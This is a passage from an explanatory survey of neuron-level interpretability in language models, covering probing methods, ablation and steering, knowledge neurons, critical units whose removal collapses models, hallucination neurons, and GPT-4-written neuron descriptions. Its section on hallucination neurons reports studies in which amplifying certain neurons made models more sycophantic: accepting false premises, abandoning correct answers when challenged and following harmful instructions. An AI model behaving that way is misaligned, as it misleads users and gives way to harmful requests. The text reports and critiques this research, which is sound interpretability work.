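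This difference may have more to do with vocabulary than with grammar. A neuron can detect months by responding to twelve words, and the top ten words for one of the month neurons were nine months and "presidential". There are thousands of nouns, and a network could cover them with many neurons that each respond to some of them. The counts also depend on the penalties and the 25 per cent cutoff, so they are more useful for comparing classes than as absolute numbers.

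Many neurons also duplicate one another. Sajjad and colleagues report that Dalvi and others (2020) grouped the neurons of pretrained models by how strongly their activations correlated and judged 85 per cent of them redundant. They could also discard at least 92 per cent of the neurons when using the activations as inputs to classifiers for particular tasks. For several tasks, fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons preserved more than 97 per cent of the performance. The experiment removed neurons only from a classifier's inputs, so it doesn't show that the model itself would work without them.

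Training can encourage such duplication. Dropout, a common training technique that switches off random units, discourages a network from relying on any single unit. Sajjad and colleagues cite Li and others, who found neurons specialised in word frequency in word vectors trained without dropout. In the vectors trained with dropout, the same information was spread more redundantly.

Redundancy makes rankings harder to interpret. If ten neurons carry nearly the same signal, the method's penalty or small differences in the data may determine which one ranks first. A different sample of text could then produce a different "most important neuron" even if the model stayed the same.

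### The sentiment unit

The best-known neuron found this way tracks the sentiment of product reviews. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained an LSTM variant to predict the next byte of text in over 82 million Amazon reviews. They chose reviews because they planned to test the network's grasp of sentiment on similar texts. According to Sajjad and colleagues, they then applied a linear classifier with an L1 penalty. Radford and colleagues claimed that a single unit held enough information to predict accurately whether a review was positive or negative.

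Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, re-examined the sentiment unit and found that removing it from the classifier's inputs barely affected sentiment detection and sometimes improved it. A classifier using 100 randomly chosen units also outperformed one using the sentiment unit.

The re-analysis undermines the idea that the network stores sentiment in one place, but it does not contradict the original association. One unit can follow sentiment closely while many others jointly carry the same information, and an L1 penalty tends to select that unit and leave out the others. Comparing 100 units with one also gives the larger group an advantage.

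The classifier's input was the network's state after the last character of the text. Donnelly and Roegiest used adversarial examples (texts designed to mislead a classifier) to show that this state is particularly sensitive to how a text ends. A mostly positive review that ends with a complaint could therefore mislead the classifier. The association holds best for reviews whose endings match their overall tone.

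### Searching for the best group of neurons

The 50 neurons ranked highest by weight are not necessarily the best group of 50, and even 768 neurons form too many groups (2^768) to test them all. A greedy search, which picks the best single neuron, then the neuron that adds most to it, and so on, requires far fewer tests. But with an ordinary probe, choosing 50 of 768 neurons this way would still mean training more than 37,000 probes for each concept.

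Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, found a way to train only one. For each value v of a grammatical attribute, such as past or present tense, they fitted a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) to the activation vectors of the words with that value. For any group C of neurons, the probability of v is then

p(v | h_C) = p(v) N(h_C | μ_v, Σ_v) / Σ_v′ p(v′) N(h_C | μ_v′, Σ_v′)

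Here h_C holds the activations of the neurons in C, p(v) is how common the value v is, and N is the density of the Gaussian with mean μ_v and covariance matrix Σ_v. The sum in the denominator runs over all values v′. To evaluate a new group of neurons, one only has to select their entries from the means and covariances, without retraining.

This probe can also detect patterns that the simpler scores miss. Suppose a neuron's activation is near 0 for present-tense verbs and near −3 or 3, equally often, for past-tense verbs. The two averages are equal, so the difference of averages is zero, and a linear probe can't reliably separate the tenses either. The Gaussian probe can because it also models how widely each tense's values spread.

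The study covered 36 languages and used the final layer of multilingual BERT, so its "neurons" were residual-stream coordinates. Two coordinates were enough to separate most English past-tense verbs from present-tense ones. On average, about 35 coordinates captured most of the information the probe could extract about an attribute. In fastText, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector, about 10 were enough.

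Torroba Hennigen and colleagues warn against relying on accuracy alone. In Latin, the probe was right slightly more than 65 per cent of the time, but always guessing the most common value would have done equally well. They therefore gave priority to mutual information, which measures how much the activations reduce uncertainty about the attribute and was roughly zero for Latin.

The Gaussian assumption is the method's main weakness. Where activations don't follow a bell curve, the probe models them badly, and its estimate of the information can fall as neurons are added, even though the true amount cannot, since extra neurons can always be ignored. MLP neurons would probably fit the assumption worse than BERT's outputs do, because of GeLU.

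Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, avoided the assumption by training a single linear probe on constantly changing groups of neurons, with the rest set to zero. This trains the probe to work with any group, whereas the probe of Dalvi and colleagues was trained on every neuron at once and then tested with most of them missing. In tests on 29 combinations of language and attribute in six languages, the new method generally found more information than either earlier probe. Nonlinear versions brought only modest gains.

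### Good probes and good rankings

Researchers usually tested a ranking of neurons by giving the top ones to the probe that had produced the ranking and measuring the probe's accuracy. Antverg and Belinkov argue that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. A strong probe may be more accurate with badly chosen neurons than a weak probe is with the right ones.

They separated the two by pairing each probe with rankings from other methods. Their main experiments used multilingual BERT and covered nine languages, 13 grammatical attributes and three layers, for a total of 156 combinations. For each combination, they ran both the linear probe and the Gaussian probe with seven rankings: the linear, Gaussian and difference-of-averages rankings, the reverse of each, and a random one.

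In almost half of the 156 cases, every proper ranking beat the random one and the random one beat every reversed one, whichever probe was used. In the other cases, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons. Sometimes one probe, Gaussian or linear, was more accurate with random or reversed neurons than the other was with its own best neurons. When the linear probe won this way, the Gaussian probe could be less accurate than always guessing the most common label. Someone comparing only the published accuracies would have attributed these gaps to the rankings.

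Rankings can be compared more fairly under the same probe. All three methods generally ranked informative neurons above uninformative ones. The Gaussian ranking was best for small groups of neurons, and even the linear probe did better with it than with its own ranking. The linear ranking overtook it as the groups grew. Antverg and Belinkov suggest that a greedy search misses more good combinations as the group grows, and that the Gaussian method misses informative neurons whose activations aren't distributed in a bell curve. The ranking based on the difference of averages usually came last.

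Part of the Gaussian probe's advantage came from memorising words. A probe that learns to recognise the word "the" from its activations can label it as an article without finding anything that represents articles in general. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced control tasks, which give each word in the vocabulary a random label that it keeps wherever it occurs, so "cat" might always be 1 and "run" always 0. Because the labels are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label.

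A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe scores 95 per cent on parts of speech and 90 per cent on random labels, and another scores 92 and 60. The second gives better evidence that the neurons encode parts of speech, because its selectivity is 32 points and the first probe's is only 5. In Antverg and Belinkov's experiments, the linear probe was more selective than the Gaussian one with every ranking once the groups of neurons were large enough. In most of the part-of-speech cases, the Gaussian probe did suspiciously well with bad rankings. Memorisation helps with parts of speech because many of the labels cover small, fixed sets of words, such as pronouns.

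A control task shows whether a probe memorises words, but not whether the labels correlate with some other property that the neurons encode instead. Even if a probe is selective, the model may not use the information the probe detects, which is the other pitfall that Antverg and Belinkov describe.

### The same concept in different languages

Researchers can compare rankings across languages to investigate whether a multilingual model uses the same neurons for a concept in each one. In Antverg and Belinkov's data, the difference-of-averages rankings for grammatical number in Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 neurons. Two random sets of 100 neurons out of 768 would share about 13 (100 × 100 / 768).

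However, the size of the overlap depends heavily on the method. The Gaussian rankings rarely agreed across languages. Ranking by the difference of averages may exaggerate agreement because, without normalisation, a coordinate with unusually large values can rank high for any attribute in any language. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, the top coordinates overlapped at least as much as expected by chance, even for unrelated attributes. Antverg and Belinkov take this as a sign that some neurons encode several attributes, but differences in scale would produce a similar pattern.

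Other methods also find neurons shared across languages. In *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (2022), Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues probed for 14 grammatical categories in 43 languages and found significant overlap between languages in the neurons that encode each category. The extent of the overlap varied with the category, the similarity of the languages and the amount of training data. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) uses interventions instead of probes and reports shared neurons for grammatical agreement in models that predict the next word.

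### Sparse probing of MLP neurons

These studies all examined LSTM units or coordinates of a layer's output. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) instead studied MLP neurons, which are neurons in the sense used here. They probed seven Pythia models, openly available transformers with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for over 100 concepts ranging from parts of speech and programming languages to the occupations of famous people.

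Their probes could use at most k neurons. They first narrowed the candidates to neurons whose average activation differed greatly between the classes. For larger k, they started with many neurons, kept those with the largest weights, retrained, and repeated this until k remained. For small k, they used an optimisation method that can provably find the best set of these candidates. If a probe with k = 1 does well, a single neuron is enough to detect the concept in the dataset. If accuracy is low for one neuron and high for several, the concept is in some way spread over a group.

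Single neurons worked best as indicators of properties of a whole passage. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for French text, for code in the programming language Go, and for patent documents, mostly in the middle layers. One neuron in the one-billion-parameter model was active at the word "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use that word. When the researchers set the French neuron in the smallest model to zero, the prediction error on French text rose by 8 per cent on average, and other contexts were nearly unaffected. In the largest model, which has more than 40 times as many neurons, setting one to zero raised the error by only 0.2 per cent.

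Compound words such as "social security" gave a different result. The researchers compared each of 21 compounds with phrases that shared only one of its two words, and found many neurons that separated the compound from those phrases almost perfectly. On a much wider range of text, though, these neurons responded to a great variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model was active for both "prime factors" and "International Coven". It had looked monosemantic because the probing dataset lacked the phrases that would have revealed its other roles.

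Groups of these neurons were more informative than single ones. Three neurons in one layer each responded to "social security" and to many other phrases, but those other phrases differed from neuron to neuron. Adding the three activations therefore separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed.

A concept can be spread over several neurons in different ways, and a probe's accuracy alone does not show which. "Athlete" might correspond to separate neurons for footballers, tennis players and so on. "Living female soccer player" might combine a neuron for living people, one for women and one for soccer. In all of these cases, a probe using one neuron would do badly and a probe using several would do well. For athletes, one can check whether only one of the neurons is active for each person, but this check does not work for combinations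 such as "living female soccer player".

Larger models represented concepts with fewer neurons on average, but the trend was uneven. Only larger models had dedicated neurons for facts about people and for some programming languages, while the representation of parts of speech and compound words changed little with size. Sometimes the same label seemed to require more neurons in a larger model. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting online.

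To see how well a neuron matches a label, they measured its precision (the share of its detections that are correct) and its recall (the share of the concept's occurrences that it detects). They combined the two in the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Low precision with high recall suggests that a neuron is polysemantic or responds to a broader concept than the label, while high precision with low recall suggests that it responds to a narrower concept. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, two neurons did not match any standard grammatical category. One was active on all passive verbs but also on neighbouring prepositions, and the other was active on most verbs but not on passive ones.

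A high F1 score can still be misleading, because probing datasets usually contain the concept far more often than ordinary text does. Suppose a neuron is active on 99 per cent of the words in titles and 1 per cent of all other words. On a dataset with equal numbers of both, its F1 score is 0.99. Now suppose that one word in 1,000 of ordinary text belongs to a title. In a million words, the neuron is active on 990 of the 1,000 title words and 9,990 of the 999,000 other words, so only 9 per cent of its activations occur in titles.

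Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect the titles of scientific papers. One neuron had an F1 score above 0.95, but paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and section titles accounted for the rest.

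## Evidence from changing a neuron and watching the output

A neuron's activation can track a concept almost perfectly without influencing the model's predictions. To test for this influence, researchers change the activation while the model processes a text, let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare the output with that of the unaltered model. The result depends on the value they substitute for the original activation.

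### Four kinds of intervention

Ablation removes a neuron's influence. Zero ablation sets its activation to zero, so the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream. Mean ablation sets the activation to its average over a dataset, so the neuron adds the same vector at every token of every text.

Suppose a neuron's activation lies between 4.9 and 5.1 at every token of every text. The neuron carries almost no information about the text, but the later layers learned to work with its nearly constant contribution, much as they did with the biases. Zero ablation removes this contribution and may cause many errors. Mean ablation changes the activation by about 0.1 at most and will hardly affect the output. A researcher who used only zero ablation could wrongly conclude that the neuron encodes important information about the text.

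Other interventions aim to change the output in a particular way. Researchers can shift a neuron's activation from its average for one class towards its average for another, for example from singular nouns towards plural ones. In steering, they set the activation to a value they choose or multiply it by a fixed factor, then check whether the output changes as they predicted.

| Intervention | New value of the activation a | Question it answers |
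|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Does the output depend on the neuron's whole contribution, including any constant part? |
| Mean ablation | The average of a over a dataset | Does the output depend on how a varies from text to text? |
| Shift towards another class | a plus a multiple of the difference between the class averages | Does moving a in the direction of another class change the concept, and only the concept? |
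| Steering | A chosen value, or a multiplied by a factor | Can the neuron bring about a predicted change in the output? |

Ablation tests whether something the model already does depends on a neuron, while steering tests whether the neuron can produce behavior that would not otherwise occur. A neuron can show an effect in either test without showing one in the other.

### Information that the model does not use

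The second pitfall that Antverg and Belinkov describe is to assume that a model uses whatever a probe can find in it. A probe learns to extract a concept from the activations, but the model's later layers learned to do something else with them. If a neuron had an activation of 1 for past-tense verbs, 0 for all others, and output weights of zero, a probe could read the tense from it without error, but the neuron would add nothing to the residual stream. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, report a milder case in a small transformer, Pythia-70m, where only some of the learned features that mark plural nouns affect the following verb.

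Antverg and Belinkov tested their rankings of multilingual BERT's coordinates by intervening in English, Spanish and French sentences. The model's task was to reproduce each word of a sentence it could see in full. They took the 768-number vector of every word that had the attribute in question, at layer 2, 7 or 12, changed the top-ranked coordinates, and ran the rest of the model. (These are residual-stream coordinates, not MLP neurons.)

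The researchers measured the error rate and also what they call "correct lemma, wrong value", which is the share of all predictions in which the model produces a word with the right lemma (dictionary form) but the wrong grammatical value. If they are trying to change the tense of "makes", then "made" counts. "Prepared" does not count because it is a different verb, and "make" does not count because its tense is the same.

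To shift a word from label z to label z′, they replaced each selected coordinate h_k with

h_k + α_k (q(z′)_k − q(z)_k)

where q(z) is again the average vector of all words with label z. The coefficient α_k is largest for the top-ranked coordinate and falls to zero for the lowest-ranked one. They set the largest coefficient to 8, because smaller values produced few of the intended changes and larger ones produced more unrelated errors.

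For Spanish gender at layer 2, shifting the 50 coordinates with the largest difference in averages caused errors in 49 per cent of predictions. About three quarters of these errors, or 37 per cent of all predictions, had the right lemma with the wrong gender, which was the intended change. Setting the same 50 coordinates to zero caused errors in only 1 per cent of predictions, and none of these were the intended change.

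Ablation was generally uninformative. Antverg and Belinkov could usually zero about 400 coordinates in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in the later layers, without changing the output. When errors appeared, the model mostly produced common words such as "and". After 600 or 700 ablations, it produced mainly punctuation. In some cases, zeroing the lowest-ranked coordinates first gave better results than zeroing the highest-ranked ones first.

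Shifting did separate the rankings, and their order differed from the order in the probing tests. These are the results at layer 12, at the point where shifting more coordinates stopped helping:

| Attribute | Linear probe ranking | Gaussian probe ranking | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% with 60 coordinates | 41% with 120 | 46% with 30 |
| Spanish number | 23% with 150 | 16% with 140 | 40% with 80 |
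| Spanish gender | 26% with 130 | 16% with 110 | 35% with 60 |

The percentages are the shares of predictions that had the right lemma but the wrong value. The Gaussian ranking did worst here, although it had been the best for small groups of coordinates when the test was a probe's accuracy. The difference of averages, which had usually come last in the probing tests, was usually the most effective here.

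Some of that success comes from the experiment's design. Each shift is proportional to the difference between the class averages, so ranking coordinates by that difference selects the ones the intervention will move furthest. The shifts are also far larger than natural variation. In the earlier "cat" and "dogs" example, neuron 1 averages 0.2 for singular words and 1.2 for plural ones. A coefficient of 8 would move "cat" from 0.1 to 8.1, although no plural word exceeds 1.3. The experiment shows that later layers respond to these coordinates in a way specific to gender or tense, but those layers may respond differently to the values that occur in ordinary text.

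### Number units and the control of translation

In "The letters beside the old lamp are", the verb has to agree with "letters", five words back. An LSTM has to carry the number of that noun forward in its state, past the singular "lamp". In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) used ablation and other methods to study how single units in an LSTM do this. They found that two "number units" largely handle the information over long distances.

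Other units partly control the two number units, and independent tests showed that these controlling units track the syntax of the sentence. This is stronger evidence than ablation alone because it also explains how the number units keep the right information past the second noun. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that LSTMs do, to some extent, genuinely process syntax. The finding may not extend to transformers, whose attention blocks can access the noun directly, which makes units that store its number less necessary.

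In transformers, Solinsky and Pakhomov changed learned features instead of neurons. When they removed "plural" features from the subject of a prompt such as "the men in the park", the model continued with a singular verb. When they added those features to a singular subject, it continued with a plural verb. The corresponding singular features had less effect. Solinsky and Pakhomov suggest that the model marks only the plural and treats the singular as the default.

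Bau and others (2019) tried something similar with translation networks. They changed the activations of neurons associated with tense, number or gender and checked whether the translation changed accordingly. They could control tense more easily than number or gender. The difficulty with gender does not show that the network lacks neurons for it, since the information may be spread over more neurons than the researchers changed.

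### Knowledge neurons

Grammatical categories recur in almost every sentence, so a network could be expected to devote neurons to them. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022) argued more boldly that a handful of MLP neurons in BERT express a single fact, such as the capital of Ireland. They treated a fact as a triple of two entities and the relation between them, and tested it with fill-in-the-blank prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ____".

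To find the neurons for a fact, they gave every neuron an attribution score:

score = ā ∫₀¹ P′(γā) dγ

Here ā is the neuron's actual activation, P(v) is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activation is v, and P′(v) is the slope of P at v. As γ runs from 0 to 1, the activation rises from zero to ā, and the integral averages the slope along the way.

Averaging the slope matters when the output levels off before the neuron reaches its actual activation. Suppose the actual activation is 2 and the probability of "Dublin" is 0.30 at activation 0, 0.68 at 1 and 0.70 at 2. The slope at 2 is close to zero, which suggests that the neuron has little effect. The integral includes the steep rise between 0 and 1, so it gives a score of 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40.

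In general, the score equals P(ā) − P(0), the fall in probability that zero ablation of this neuron would cause. Ablating the selected neurons on the same prompts therefore mostly confirms how the researchers selected them. Evidence that the neurons hold the fact has to come from other tests, such as whether ablation leaves other answers alone, whether the neurons respond to new wordings, and whether changing them changes the fact. (Gradient-based attribution also underlies the tracing of circuits made of neurons.)

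Some neurons may score highly on a prompt only because they respond to its wording, so the method compares several prompts for the same fact. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a procedure from Dai and colleagues. They kept neurons that reached 20 per cent of the maximum score on at least 70 per cent of the prompts, then adjusted the 70 per cent threshold until between two and five neurons remained. The groups are therefore small partly because of the procedure.

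Dai and colleagues report that suppressing these neurons weakened the expression of the fact and amplifying them strengthened it. According to Niu and colleagues, suppression left the probabilities of other tokens largely unchanged. The neurons also tended to be active in ordinary texts that expressed the fact. In two case studies they call preliminary, Dai and colleagues used the neurons to update or erase facts without retraining the model. They examined only fill-in-the-blank prompts and leave open whether the model can use the stored facts for reasoning.

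### Objections to knowledge neurons

Niu and colleagues applied the same method to agreement between determiners and nouns, as in "those horses" rather than "that horses". They found one neuron in BERT for both "these" and "those" and another for both "this" and "that". The method selected the plural neuron for every determiner-noun pair with "these" or "those", and the singular one for 93 per cent of pairs with "this" and 75 per cent of pairs with "that".

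Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural modifiers less likely, including "both" and "several", which had not been used in the search, and made most singular ones more likely. But it also made "scattered" less likely, which usually precedes a plural noun but can precede a singular one, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together, not the grammatical rule. Suppressing the singular neuron had a weaker effect, an asymmetry that Solinsky and Pakhomov later found in other models too.

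The shifts in probability rarely changed the model's choice. In one test, suppressing the neurons reduced how often BERT preferred the grammatical form from 100 to 94.8 per cent. In the three other tests that Niu and colleagues list, the figure fell by between 2.0 and 2.7 percentage points. For facts, they cite an evaluation by Yao and others in which editing knowledge neurons produced the desired new answer between 1.66 and 47.86 per cent of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

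Niu and colleagues also examined ROME, a more successful method by Meng and others that edits an MLP's weights instead of its activations. ROME produced the new answer in at least 96 per cent of cases, but the change did not carry over to closely related statements. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues therefore argue that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns", or associations between particular wordings, rather than knowledge.

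The low rate of changed choices is weak evidence against the original claim, because a model that strongly prefers "those horses" can lose much of that preference and still choose correctly. Other neurons may also carry the same information. The failures with "tooth pain" are stronger evidence, since editing the place where a fact is stored should affect every wording that depends on that fact. However, those failures concern a different editing method, and the demand that an edit also work in reverse assumes that a model stores "Ottawa is the capital of Canada" and "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" in the same place.

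*Knowledge Localization* (2024) found that some facts cannot be traced to a fixed set of neurons. It suggested that neurons are associated with a particular query rather than a fact, and that attention blocks help select them. This revision incorporates the main point of the criticism, that different ways of asking may depend on different neurons, but keeps the idea that neurons contribute to the answers.

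### Why a null result is weak evidence

Suppose three neurons each add 1 to a model's preference for a plural verb and everything else subtracts 0.5, for a total of 2.5. Removing any one of the neurons leaves 1.5, removing any two leaves 0.5, and only removing all three reverses the choice. Someone who removed them one at a time and watched only the chosen word would conclude that none of them affected whether the verb was singular or plural.

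Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found an extreme case of this, in which removing small sets of units together destroyed a model's ability to produce language. They then tested every subset of four such units in two small Llama models. The table reports perplexity. A perplexity of 18 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely tokens.

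| Units set to zero | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

Removing one of the four units raised perplexity by at most 3 per cent, and in one case lowered it slightly. These results give no reason to expect the collapse that occurs when all four are removed.

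Qin and colleagues attribute this to the remaining units, which they think can partly compensate. The other units may already carry the same information, in which case they do not change after an ablation. Or later layers may respond to the altered residual stream by contributing more. The experiment measured only the final output, so it does not distinguish redundancy among units from compensation by later layers.

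Normalisation can cause some compensation by itself. Suppose the residual stream holds (3, 4) and a block divides the stream by its length, 5, before using it. The block receives (0.6, 0.8). If an ablation removes the 3, the stream becomes (0, 4), its length falls to 4, and the block receives (0, 1). The second coordinate now has more influence on the block, although no neuron has learned to act as a backup.

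A neuron that fails an ablation test may still pass a steering test. Qin and colleagues cite Gong and others (2025), who report that amplifying "super-neurons" strongly changes a model's behaviour but masking them has only a modest effect.

### Why a large effect is weak evidence of meaning

Qin and colleagues studied 21 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each, disabling 3 to 45 units was enough to make the model collapse. In the 72-billion-parameter model, removing three units raised perplexity on encyclopedia text from about 10 to about 22,000. Most of the units were in the down projection, the matrix W_out in the earlier formula. They are apparently output coordinates of the MLP block, not neurons in the sense used here.

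When Qin and colleagues disabled the critical units in three models of about 70 billion parameters, scores on seven benchmarks, including mathematics, programming and factual questions, all fell to zero. They also asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France. It gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with one critical unit disabled, 0.46 with two disabled and 0.000005 with all three disabled. A researcher who looked only at this question might wrongly conclude that the three units store the capital of France.

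To rule out general damage, researchers must show that an ablation leaves unrelated abilities intact. Ablating the French neuron in the smallest Pythia model, for example, hardly affected the model's performance on other text.

Comparing the chosen neurons with random ones is a weaker control than comparing them with neurons from the same layer whose usual contributions are about as large. Most random neurons contribute little at any given token, so disabling almost any strongly active neuron will have a greater effect. In the large models that Qin and colleagues tested, disabling random units raised perplexity only gradually, so a comparison with random units would have seemed to confirm the false claim about Paris.

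### Neurons associated with hallucination

Recent studies have used these methods to look for neurons behind a model's general behaviour. Chen and others (2024) reported that changing about 5 per cent of neurons could restore 90 per cent of a model's safety behaviour. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for a much smaller group associated with hallucination, the production of plausible but false answers.

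Researchers asked a model each question in TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly, without ever declining to answer. For every MLP neuron, they measured the length of the vector it added to the residual stream, divided by the length of the whole block's output, and averaged this over the tokens of the answer. They then trained a linear probe with an L1 penalty to detect false answers from these values, and called the neurons with positive weights "H-Neurons".

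The measure uses only the length of a neuron's contribution, so it treats an activation of −5.7 the same as one of +5.7. All six models in the study have gated neurons, whose positive and negative activations can have different causes and opposite effects. An H-Neuron may therefore combine two different responses.

The selected neurons made up between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 in the model. Probes using them detected false answers on TriviaQA with 70 to 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 56 to 68 per cent for probes using the same number of random neurons. Probes using the selected neurons also generally did better on biomedical questions and on questions about invented things, though in Llama-3.1-8B their accuracy on invented things was 43.1 per cent, compared with 50.6 per cent for random neurons.

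Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. They proposed that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for even when the result is untrue or unsafe. Four benchmarks measured how often a model accepted a false premise, adopted false information from the prompt, abandoned a correct answer when challenged, or followed a harmful instruction. These rates generally rose as the factor increased, with an average slope of about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If the slopes are in percentage points per unit of the factor, going from 0 to 3 raised the rates by about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones.

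In Gemma-3-4B, the smallest model, the tendency to give in to a challenge first rose and then fell as amplification increased. Gao and colleagues suggest that strong amplification may push a model's internal values outside their normal range.

The main results on scaling leave out the random neurons used as a control for detection. This is a serious gap, because a generally damaged model might also overlook a false premise, abandon a correct answer or fail to refuse a harmful request. Damage is a less likely explanation for the results on the benchmark with false information in the prompt, where a model has to find and repeat that information. The selection procedure also offered some protection against general damage, since Gao and colleagues set the strength of the L1 penalty partly by how well the model still answered TriviaQA questions with the chosen neurons suppressed.

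Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and in MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family. They also found small sets of two to nine neurons that could be used to detect false answers. Detection was excellent for biomedical questions and weak for a set of ordinary web questions. They describe the advantage over chance as larger than in the original study, but the two studies measured detection differently, so the figures are not comparable.

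They also suppressed and doubled the activations of the selected neurons and measured the percentage of correct answers:

| Model and questions | Suppressed | Unchanged | Doubled | "Random baseline" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, general knowledge | 47.2 | 49.6 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| MedGemma 4B, biomedical | 47.7 | 48.6 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

Suppression lowered accuracy by 2.4 and 0.9 points, and both drops were statistically significant (p < 0.001 and p = 0.026). This is unexpected, because if the neurons cause false answers, suppressing them should raise accuracy. One possible reason is that the scoring counted refusals as incorrect, so a model that refused more often would seem less accurate.

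Cavus and colleagues conclude that random neurons from the same layers do not reproduce the effect. They do not explain the "random baseline" column, but it presumably gives the accuracy after the same intervention on random neurons. If so, random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points in Gemma and raised it by 1.8 points in MedGemma, which is twice the size of the effect from the selected neurons. The significance tests compared suppression with the unchanged model, not with random neurons. They also did not check whether the interventions harmed other abilities, and they call this check the most important next step.

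Their evidence about which neurons the probe selects is clearer. The probe selected 22 neurons across three sets of questions in Gemma, and 19 of them had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with at least one neuron it did not select. When the researchers replaced the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty, at most a quarter of the original neurons remained among the top-ranked ones. When they resampled the training data, on average between 45 and 69 per cent of the neurons selected in at least one of two samples were selected in both. No neuron was selected for all three sets of questions. The probe is therefore detecting a signal that many neurons share, and which neurons it selects depends heavily on the penalty and the data.

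## Descriptions written and scored by language models

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a short description of every neuron in the much smaller GPT-2 XL and to help score the descriptions. They did this to avoid both the slow reading of excerpts by hand and the fixed lists of concepts that probes need. Most later work on machine-written descriptions adapts their procedure.

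### How the simulation score works

The procedure involves three models. The subject model contains the neurons that researchers want to describe. An explainer model receives the few excerpts, out of tens of thousands, that activate a neuron most, along with the activation at each token, and writes a description such as "days of the week". A simulator model then receives the description and some excerpts without their activations, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations a and the simulated ones s:

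r = Σ (a_i − ā)(s_i − s̄) / √(Σ (a_i − ā)² × Σ (s_i − s̄)²)

The sums run over tokens, and ā and s̄ are the averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and a score of 0 means there is no linear relation between them.

Suppose a neuron's activations at five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. Both averages are 2. The products of the deviations add up to 60, and the squared deviations add up to 48 and 80, so r = 60 / √(48 × 80), or about 0.97. The score is this high even though the description misses the weaker response. If the description captured only the weaker response, and the simulator predicted 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, the score would be 0. The strongest activations therefore largely determine the score.

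Bills and colleagues also devised a causal score, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university course notes, call the gold standard. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures how much the subject model's predictions change:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

D(simulated) is the average change in next-token probabilities after this replacement, and D(average) is the change after mean ablation. If the simulated activations change the probabilities by 0.002 and the average activation changes them by 0.010, the score is 0.8. This calculation takes a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found was a reasonable proxy. They also checked that people preferred the higher-scoring descriptions, in case the explainer was writing text that helped the simulator but meant little to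 people.

### Results for GPT-2 XL

In a summary with the same title as the paper, OpenAI reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the average score as 0.151. OpenAI called most of the well-described neurons "not very interesting" and also found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 did not understand.

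Scores fell from the early layers to the later ones. They also fell sharply as the subject model grew, which OpenAI suggests may be because later layers are harder to explain. This is a problem because the method's developers hope to eventually apply it to their largest models.

A low score may mean that the description is wrong, that the simulator failed to apply a correct one, or that the neuron has no short description. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, favour the last explanation, pointing to neurons that are polysemantic or don't match any human concept. But people wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 and were also better at simulating neurons. Scores improved when OpenAI used a larger model to write the descriptions, or asked GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its description after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

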